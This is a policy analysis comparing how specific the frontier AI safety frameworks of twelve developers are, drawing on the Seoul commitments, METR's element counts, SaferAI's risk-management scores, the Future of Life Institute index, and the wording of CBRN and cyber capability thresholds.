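# Specificity gaps between the safety frameworks of late-adopting and safety-adjacent AI developers

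## The Seoul commitments and the companies that answered them

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks cover severe dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or automating attacks on a power grid. Companies write their own frameworks and name them differently. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

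Three of the twelve developers published their frameworks before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The other nine published after the summit, where the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a written pledge by sixteen companies. The pledge required rather little of the nine. Whether they promise less than the three, and whether they do so for lack of means or by choice, depends in part on those requirements.

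### What the signatories promised

The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings. The first five commit signatories to assessing a model's risks before they release it. Signatories will also set thresholds, meaning levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and monitor how close a model comes to them. They will describe how they will keep risk below the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one anyway. If no measure suffices, they will not develop or deploy the model. They will also keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments.

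The sixth paragraph commits signatories to assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five. The last two commit them to publishing how they are implementing the pledge, sharing further detail with governments, and explaining what part governments, academics and the public play in checking the companies.

The signatories also affirmed practices that were already current in 2024, including red-teaming and the protection of model weights. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find out what harm it can cause. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can remove the model's restrictions and run it anywhere. Each company agreed to publish its framework before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025.

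The commitments are loosely worded almost throughout. A company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards around the model or by the setting in which people use it. Tech Monitor pointed out at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition. One sentence sets a standard: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But it leaves open who should be able to make that assessment, so a company that can assess its own threshold in private arguably satisfies it.

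The promise to stop has the same weakness. A signatory goes ahead only if it assesses that the remaining risk is below the threshold, so the company that set the threshold also judges whether its model has crossed it. Signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. On a plain reading, a developer whose model has passed a threshold could publish a higher one, give its reasons and stay within the pledge.

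The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, each time qualifying a commitment that an outsider would want to be firm: risk assessment before and during training, the use of external evaluations, government input into thresholds, and the confidential sharing of detail with governments. The last paragraph is looser still. It requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company could comply by stating in one sentence that it involves no outsiders. Companies may also withhold sensitive commercial information from publication if disclosing it would do harm disproportionate to the public benefit, and the text names only the company to make that judgment.

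The pledge is also limited to "frontier AI", which the signatories defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A developer whose models trail the leaders can honestly argue that none of them are in scope yet. That is a legitimate reason to publish a framework with little detail, which makes the lack of detail harder to interpret.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported when the companies signed that the pledge was voluntary and included an exception to public transparency. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told reporters that the promise to halt extremely risky models was welcome but that regulation would have to accompany it. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, called international agreement on "red lines" vital. The pledge contains no such agreement, since each company sets its own red lines.

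Stricter wording might well have attracted fewer signatures, and in 2024 the methods for measuring most of these risks were immature. But the wording is loose enough that both careful and careless frameworks can comply, so readers have to judge a framework mainly against what other companies managed to write.

### Who published, and when

Four more companies later joined the original sixteen: Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The British government last extended the official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. Of the twenty signatories, these twelve have published a safety framework:

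| Company | Framework | First published | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Magic (coding start-up) | AGI Readiness Policy | Summer 2024 | First version, as of December 2025 |
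| Naver (South Korean internet company) | AI Safety Framework | Summer 2024 | First version, as of December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | New version by mid-2026 |
| G42 (technology group in Abu Dhabi) | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | First version, as of December 2025 |
| Cohere (Canadian developer of business models) | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | First version, as of December 2025 |
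| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | First version, as of December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | First version, as of December 2025 |
| xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 | Updated by mid-2026 |
| NVIDIA (chipmaker) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Early 2025 | First version, as of December 2025 |

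Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first versions of their frameworks over a span of eight months, whereas most of the other companies published theirs around the Paris summit. An index that METR dates to 8 February 2025 already includes Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. These companies very much appear to have been meeting a deadline. The timing is weak evidence about the quality of their frameworks, but it suggests that most of them would not have existed in early 2025 without the pledge.

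The two groups also differ in how often they have revised their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in its ninth version, and Google DeepMind lists four versions of its own framework. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows revisions for only one of the nine later publishers, xAI. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety, lists both Meta and xAI among the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks by mid-2026.

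OpenAI's position is less settled. OpenAI (2023) issued the first version of its framework as a beta and replaced it sixteen months later with version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company announced another rewrite in August 2026, saying that the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. Two weeks later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company still used the framework, placing a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) had also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which has the same title as Microsoft's and explains how OpenAI's practices line up with Californian and European law. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

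Six signatories had published no framework by December 2025: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China, Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, still had none in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute urged it and Mistral to publish one. METR does not count IBM or Samsung among the twelve either. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not write a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or appliance itself.

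Eight other companies signed the same pledge as the nine later publishers but did less, producing either nothing or something other than a framework. A comparison confined to published frameworks leaves these eight out, so it understates the gap between the early three and the rest of the signatories.

A company could also publish a framework without doing what the pledge described. METR checked the twelve documents for common elements and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The early three have all of these elements, as do Meta, G42 and Microsoft, but none of the other six do. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, although the pledge explicitly calls for thresholds of some kind. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a threshold could count even if it was too vague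 for anyone to tell when a model had reached it.

### What the frameworks cover

The threats that companies list most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which models do the work of expert researchers and so speed up the development of more capable models. Many frameworks include biological weapons in a wider category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Beyond these threats, coverage varies considerably. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are real harms, but most fall well short of the catastrophes that the other companies describe. The pledge does not list which risks count as "severe", so it gives no basis for calling Cohere's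 choice wrong.

Companies usually describe CBRN danger in terms of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A statement about uplift must therefore specify whose ability is meant and what the baseline is. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns novices with a basic technical background, and the baseline is the tools available in 2021. Testers can estimate uplift directly, by running a trial in which only some participants have the model, or indirectly, from how accurately the model answers expert questions.

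The results appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model on its abilities, testing and safeguards. Developers use different names for these reports too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is one example, with chapters on CBRN, cybersecurity and testing by outside organisations. Outsiders can check a system card for signs that a company kept the promises in its framework. Sometimes the card also reveals a difficulty in the framework. In its cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out, with confidence, that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated research.

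### Two groups and a blurred line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the safety-adjacent developers. Well before the Seoul summit, each had long-standing ties to researchers who study severe risks from AI and employed some of them. The other nine publishers are the late adopters. This division is workable, but the safety-adjacent developers are also the only three that published early, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of time.

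Suppose the three turn out to write more exactly. Perhaps their researchers knew how to. Perhaps they have simply had longer to discover where their first wording failed. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after a year and found, among other lapses, that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then clarified an ambiguous definition of the interval between tests, and lengthened the interval from three months to six. A company still on its first version may never have been through such an exercise. (Nor does the exercise always end in a stricter promise, as the longer interval shows.)

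The cut-off date is a little arbitrary too. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework four days before the governments announced the pledge, closer in time to Magic's than to Anthropic's.

Magic and G42 adopted their frameworks late but drew on the safety research community when writing them. Magic's list of threats includes autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running. Safety researchers have long worried about this, but no other company in METR's comparison gives it a category of its own. If Magic's and G42's frameworks resemble those of the early three more closely than Cohere's or Naver's do, contact with researchers would seem to matter more than an early start, though two companies are limited evidence for this.

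Meta and xAI are also hard to classify. Both develop frontier models, so neither can easily argue that it has nothing in scope, and neither is short of money. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded Meta's framework one notch below Google DeepMind's, and xAI's lower still. Wealth is generally a poor guide to which group a company belongs in, since Microsoft and Amazon are late adopters, in the same group as a start-up.

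The frameworks have also changed since METR's comparison of December 2025, the closest that researchers have made. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and both companies have since replaced those texts. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 was extensive and separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Meta and xAI have been revising their frameworks too, so changes on either side may have narrowed a gap that existed in 2025.

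## What specificity means and how it has been measured

Specificity is the degree to which an outsider could tell from a framework's text what the company must do and whether it has done it. Frameworks also differ in length, ambition and tone, which are distinct from specificity.

A clause can satisfy one half of that definition and fail the other. Suppose a company writes, "We will test every model for cyberattack ability before release." The duty is fairly clear, but nobody outside the company can see whether the tests took place. If the company adds "and publish the results on release day", anyone can check. If it instead changes "will" to "may, as appropriate", there is nothing to check, because the clause now permits releasing an untested model. Discretionary language like this leaves the company free not to act.

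Loose wording may be sensible if a framework is mainly a working document through which a company learns to manage risks that nobody has managed before, since a rigid rule could commit the company to a bad test. Specificity matters more if the framework is a promise that outsiders are supposed to hold the company to. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, drew this contrast in its study of the twelve published frameworks and concluded that they currently suit experimentation better than accountability. But the Seoul signatories did promise some accountability, including setting thresholds whose breach can be assessed.

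### Stringency, quality and practice

A framework can be specific without being demanding. Suppose two companies run the same experiment, in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure with a model's help. One company commits to restricting the model if more than 10% of the novices succeed, and the other sets the threshold at 90%. The commitments are equally specific, since an outsider could check both equally well, but the second is less stringent because it allows the release of a model that makes most novices competent. A commitment can also be stringent without being specific. "We will never release a model that could contribute to serious harm" is very strict if read literally, but almost useless as a test. A company whose models trail the leaders can also be precise with little sacrifice, by setting an exact threshold that it does not expect to reach for years.

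A commitment can be specific and still describe a bad process. For example, one developer might write "An auditor chosen by the chief executive will review our compliance each March and publish a one-page letter", and another might write "An auditor chosen by the independent directors will review our compliance each March and publish a full report". Both clauses say who does what and when, but the second auditor is much more likely to find something, because the first owes the job to the person whose decisions are under review. Detail may even make a bad process look better than it is.

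A company can have a more specific framework than another and still have worse practice. One company might write, "We will test for cyberattack ability every three months", and skip two rounds, while another writes, "We test for cyberattack ability as needed", and tests every week. SaferAI gives a real example of a company not doing what it promised: xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although it had said in its framework that it would share test results. Outsiders could notice that lapse only because xAI had made a definite commitment. If the company that tests "as needed" stopped testing, readers of its framework could not point to a broken commitment.

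The less specific a safety framework is, the more outsiders have to take the company's word for. A specificity score does not show whether the company is careless or whether its models are safe.

### Counting which elements are present

The simplest way to compare frameworks is to note which elements each one contains, as METR did. Its list of nine elements includes thresholds, conditions for halting, protection of model weights, a testing schedule, and elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full abilities. This method shows which elements a framework omits entirely, and another reader could repeat it in a day or two.

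The frameworks of Meta, G42, Microsoft and the safety-adjacent developers contain all nine elements, and those of the other six companies contain between four (Cohere) and eight (Amazon). Three elements (safeguards at deployment, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the policy) appear in all twelve documents, so they don't distinguish one company's framework from another's.

The count also cannot distinguish among the six companies at the top, even though their wording can differ greatly. OpenAI writes that it does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. xAI writes that it "may utilize" its thresholds. METR counts capability thresholds as present in both frameworks, which is correct by its own rule, but only OpenAI's sentence ties a threshold to something the company must do. The table works well for METR's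 purpose of finding what the policies had in common, but it tests only a minimum condition for specificity, since a framework must include an element to be specific about it.

### Scoring how firmly each thing is promised

SaferAI's study tries to measure what a presence table leaves out. Its researchers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

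- **Risk identification** covers how a company decides which dangers to look for and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept, and the thresholds that put this into practice.
- **Risk treatment** covers safeguards, and the continuing tests of both models and safeguards.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can object, who audits, and what the company tells outsiders.

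A framework receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means that the company does not mention the criterion, 25% that it addresses part of it with few details, 50% that it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% that the researchers could hardly imagine a better provision. Discretionary language lowers the score, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The researchers read only the frameworks and gave no credit for system cards or research papers. They reasoned that a paper may describe something the company did once, while a framework commits the company to continue doing it.

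One scoring criterion is whether the company has stated its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, for every kind of risk its framework covers. A description in words is enough, such as a scenario the company will not allow.

Meta's framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" in each of its risk areas. One is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. SaferAI gave Meta 75%. xAI quantified the harm it wants to avoid as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. It received 50% because it stated no tolerance for loss of control, the other main danger in its framework. Google DeepMind, which received 10%, wrote that its thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining that phrase, and it expressly declined to set acceptance criteria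 for misalignment.

The criterion then passes through the weights. It makes up a third of the group of criteria on defining a tolerance. That group counts for 80% of the part on setting one, that part for 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, and that dimension for 25% of the whole. Multiplying these gives

1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.023,

or about 2.3% of the overall score. The 65 points between Meta and Google DeepMind on this one criterion are therefore worth about 1.5 points overall. Meta's overall lead over Google DeepMind is one point, so a different reading of a single passage could have reversed their order.

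An outsider could apply xAI's figures more easily than Meta's list, yet Meta scored higher because it covered all its risks. xAI's wording is also less exact than it first appears. Evidence collected by the Future of Life Institute shows that the company applies its figures to events that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of such harm, so it quantifies the harm but not its probability. SaferAI has separate criteria for stating probabilities, and no company scores above 10% on them. A SaferAI score is probably best read as a measure of how much a company has promised, reduced where the promises are vague. This is close to specificity but not the same, since a short framework with a few exact clauses would still score badly.

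### What the scores show

The table shows SaferAI's scores alongside the totals from METR's comparison. SaferAI published the medians and the peer ceiling, which is the score a framework would get if it combined the best provision any company has published on each criterion. The METR totals and the two group means are calculated from the published figures, with every company weighted equally.

| Company | METR elements (of 9) | SaferAI overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
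|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
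| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| *Mean, three safety-adjacent developers* | 9.0 | 29% | 27% | 23% | 35% | 32% |
| *Mean, nine late adopters* | 6.9 | 16% | 13% | 15% | 16% | 19% |
| *Median of all twelve* | – | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| *Peer ceiling* | – | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The six companies whose frameworks contain all nine of METR's elements score between 18% and 34% on SaferAI's scale, so a framework can cover every element and still score only about half as high as another that does the same.

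Safety-adjacent developers score 29% on average, and late adopters score 16%. The difference is widest in risk treatment (35% against 16%) and narrowest in risk analysis and evaluation, where no developer scores well. The thirteen-point difference in average scores is large, given that the best framework scores only 34%.

But the gap is mostly between two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other ten. Of the 220 ways to pick three of the twelve companies, only three give a mean of 29% or more. All three include Anthropic and OpenAI, with G42, Meta or Google DeepMind as the third member. Google DeepMind reduces its group's lead. It could arguably be counted as a late adopter, since it published only four days before the pledge. The remaining pair would then average 33.5%, and the late adopters would stay at 16%.

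G42 and Meta both outscore Google DeepMind overall, and the two groups' scores overlap even more on individual dimensions. Microsoft scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on risk treatment, the dimension where the safety-adjacent group is strongest, and seven of the nine late adopters outscore Google DeepMind on governance. Meta also outscores Anthropic on risk analysis and evaluation. Long-standing ties to safety researchers predict a company's score fairly well, but they predict Google DeepMind's poorly.

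The peer ceiling, which combines the best provisions published by the twelve companies, gives a sense of what is achievable. It is 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. The ceiling is 75% in governance, against a median of 20%, but only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, against a median of 17%. The safety-adjacent developers score a little over half of the overall ceiling, and the late adopters somewhat under a third. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five (the three safety-adjacent developers, Meta and xAI) that SaferAI regards as leaders in capability.

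The ceiling is a rough figure, because no company has ever had to carry out all those provisions together, and what suits a cloud provider may not suit a start-up. It is also probably a little high, because it takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion and so includes any that the researchers happened to set too generously. The ceiling alone cannot be used to determine whether the companies below it were unable to write more or preferred not to.

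### How much weight the scores can bear

SaferAI's criteria are deliberately aspirational. They describe what would be normal in industries with decades of practice, and some of the methods they call for may not yet exist for AI, so a score of 34% does not mean that a company failed. Comparing companies' scores with each other is more informative than comparing them with 100%, because all twelve were rated on the same criteria. Even these comparisons favour companies that set out to write a complete risk management policy over those that chose to write a narrower document.

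The scores also don't measure two of the three things that people confuse with specificity, as SaferAI acknowledges. Its researchers checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could score well on thresholds that it had set far too high. They also took every commitment at face value, so they may have underrated companies with strong habits and thin documents, and overrated companies with weak habits and detailed documents.

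This kind of scoring requires a lot of judgment. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung warned about this two years earlier in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposed six tiers of quality. They expected that graders would struggle to tell the tiers apart, that many criteria would be hard to measure objectively, and that few people would have the expertise to apply them credibly. They also left their criteria unweighted, although they conceded that some must matter more than others. SaferAI did add weights, which solves that problem but requires further judgment.

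SaferAI's procedure was reasonably careful. One researcher scored three dimensions first and another scored governance, then two more reviewed every score for consistency, and the group discussed disagreements until few remained. SaferAI also published over 100,000 words explaining its reasons for each score, so readers can check and dispute any of them. But because the group settled disagreements by discussion, the final scores don't show how much independent scorers would have differed, and differences of two or three points between companies are probably too small to interpret. The thirteen-point gap between the groups is harder to attribute to differences between scorers, because they would have had to favour Anthropic and OpenAI on a great many criteria at once.

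G42's score needs separate caution because SaferAI, as it disclosed, helped G42 write its framework. This could have raised the score even if SaferAI's researchers weren't lenient, since people who know what an examiner looks for tend to include it. G42's high score is therefore weak evidence of what late adopters can do by themselves, though perhaps rather good evidence of what one can do with expert help. Leaving G42 out lowers the late adopters' mean from 16% to 15%, so the comparison between the groups hardly depends on it.

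The scores also reflect the policies at one point in time. Like METR, SaferAI assessed the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. SaferAI updated its online ranking in July 2026, but the figures in the table come from its earlier study. For that study, SaferAI left out Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a second document published in December 2025, because it considered the older policy more comprehensive.

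Finally, a group of three is so small that a fifteen-point change in one member's score would move the mean by about five points, and Google DeepMind's score is already thirteen points below OpenAI's. The averages summarize these twelve documents fairly, but they are a poor basis for predicting what another developer would write, whether or not it has ties to safety researchers.

### Asking a panel of experts

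The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index takes a third approach, relying on expert judgment with few fixed rules. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. The index has 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Reviewers give each company a letter grade per domain, using a fixed description of what an A or a C means, and the institute averages the grades. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and each decides how much weight to give the indicators in a domain. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

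Its reviewers did all the grading themselves, but its four indicators for safety frameworks match SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI supplied much of the evidence. Agreement between the two assessments therefore does not count as two independent confirmations.

Only five of the nine companies have a published framework. The Future of Life Institute also graded these five in December 2025, when the versions SaferAI scored were still in force.

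| Company | SaferAI score | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 | Main text graded in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B− | Version 3.2 (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | Version 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C− | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (April 2026) |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | August 2025 version |

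DeepSeek and Mistral received an F in July. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for their dedicated safety teams and graded them D−, although neither had a framework. The grades therefore do not measure text in the way SaferAI's scores do.

The two rankings of the five companies differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead, while the index puts Google DeepMind ahead. The fact that they read different versions of the documents does not explain this well. In December 2025, with the older versions still in force, the index had Google DeepMind three notches ahead of Meta, a wider gap than in July. The newer documents brought the two assessments closer together.

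A better explanation is that the two methods reward different things. SaferAI credited Meta with more explicit commitments to work out how harm could occur and to monitor models after release, and it marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index's reviewers were free to give such phrases little weight. They praised Google DeepMind for mapping its thresholds to recognised security levels. They also praised Meta's work on threats but thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. AI Lab Watch, which scores companies' wider safety practice, puts Google DeepMind further ahead, with 20% to Meta's 5%. Google DeepMind seems to do better the further an assessor looks beyond the exact wording of its commitments. SaferAI's ranking is more relevant to comparing specificity, but a one-point lead is too small to support any conclusion.

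xAI provides a rough check on how steady the grades are. Its framework did not change between the two editions, yet its grade fell by a notch. Possibly the reviewers' standards had risen, or a new panel member had an effect, or xAI's failure to return the institute's survey counted against it. Whatever the reason, a difference of one notch can arise without any change in the text, and one notch is all that separated Google DeepMind from Meta in July.

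Anthropic's improvement is harder to interpret, because a company can drop an important promise and become more specific about other things in the same year, and a single grade cannot show both. Its grade rose after the rewrite, even though one reviewer thought the company's retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general. The reviewers had access to both the new policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage.

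The reviewers' advice on specificity hardly varied between the groups. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. But its index covers only two of the nine late adopters. For the other seven (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA), the evidence consists of METR's table, SaferAI's scores and the wording of the frameworks.

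## How concretely the frameworks define capability thresholds

A company that sets a capability threshold promises stronger protection once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. An outsider can check that promise only if the company states whom the model would help, with what task, how much help meets the threshold, what those people could do without the model, and which test result determines whether the model has reached the threshold.

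A hypothetical threshold with all five parts might be that, in a trial with 200 participants, undergraduates who use the model complete a harmless stand-in for dangerous laboratory work at least twice as often as undergraduates who have only the internet of 2021. If any part is missing, the company has room to argue about whether the model crossed the threshold once the results come in. For instance, if it hasn't named an actor, it can test the model with experts, who need little help, and report that the model made hardly any difference. If it hasn't fixed a test result, it can decide that any score falls short of "meaningful" help.

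### Seven CBRN thresholds side by side

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Seven of the nine describe help with CBRN weapons in comparable prose. The other two are from Magic, which calls its levels illustrative, and xAI, which uses numbers. For each of the seven, the table shows the threshold that comes closest to describing help for a non-expert. The wording is current for Anthropic and Meta, whose *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from April 2026. METR collected the wording for the other five in December 2025.

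| Company | Whom the model helps | Task | How much help | Baseline | Test result that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | "Significantly help" | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated |
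| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Reference scenarios with harm "at severe scale" | "Uplift" that adds to expected harm | No generative AI | Not stated |
| Microsoft | "Medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a STEM education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | "Meaningful uplift" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon | "Non-subject matter expert" | "Reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon | "Material uplift" | Publicly available research or tools | Not stated |
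| G42 | Person with "only introductory biology experience" | Develop a biological weapon | "Enabling" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | Succeed at complex chemical or biological workflows | "Substantially contribute" | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI | Not stated |

The two groups of developers are similarly specific about the actors in their thresholds. If anything, G42's beginner in biology would be easier to recruit for a trial than Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors", because that phrase describes money and equipment but doesn't specify skill. Google DeepMind is also the least specific about the task, because its threshold refers to reference scenarios without describing them.

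Every company relies on an adjective, an adverb or a bare verb to say how much help a model must give. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's "High" threshold could mean a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables all of them. Amazon's "reliably" narrows the range a little, since a model that enables only 0.01% of novices hardly makes success reliable.

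The choice of baseline matters because some baselines shift as AI improves. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, which is a fixed standard. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, which improve every year. It mentions internet search as an example of an existing tool, but its threshold does not specify whether other AI models count. If a rival released a free model that gave novices a great deal of help, an Amazon model offering the same help would arguably add nothing "material" and so would not cross the threshold, even though a novice could do far more harm than in 2021. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by excluding generative AI from the baseline, and Meta does much the same in its criteria for which outcomes to cover. Two of the three safety-adjacent developers therefore fix a baseline here, compared with one of the four late adopters,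 a real but small difference between the groups.

None of the seven states a test result. Anthropic, a safety-adjacent developer, writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Microsoft, a late adopter, gives a similar reason for using qualitative thresholds, which it says allow flexibility while the understanding of risk assessment is still "nascent and evolving".

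When a threshold isn't tied to a fixed result, the company has to make a judgment each time. OpenAI explained in its *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as "High" as a precaution. That was the careful choice, but OpenAI's wording would equally have allowed it to wait for definitive evidence.

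The most fully specified biological threshold is Anthropic's higher one, for novel weapons, which Anthropic revised in May 2026 to track the threat more closely. A model crosses it by letting a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic thus specifies four of the five parts in some detail. It omits the test result, which may be the hardest part to supply because nobody can safely run a trial in which such a team attempts the real task.

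### Cyberattacks and automated research

Some late adopters are more concrete than the safety-adjacent developers about cyberattacks. According to the policy text in METR's comparison, one of Magic's thresholds is a model that cuts an expert attacker's costs of finding unknown vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten. Another is a model that gives a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure to an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Meta's 2025 framework described automated discovery of flaws that would take human expert teams a month or more to find, and Meta kept that figure in 2026.

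In December 2025, Google DeepMind defined its cyber threshold only as "sufficient uplift" with "high impact cyber attacks". Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time because the company thought the right level was unclear. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework now has two qualitative tiers, which the Future of Life Institute summarises as meaningful assistance and complete autonomous operations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry trade body, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member firm's framework covers advanced cyber threats, but that setting and evaluating thresholds for them can be challenging.

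OpenAI has had to apply its highest cyber threshold, "Critical", to a real model, Astra. A model meets this threshold if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. OpenAI first judged that Astra might meet it, then concluded after further evaluations that it did. The threshold was clear enough for OpenAI to investigate, but it does not specify how many systems count as "many", so another developer with the same evidence could have reached a different conclusion.

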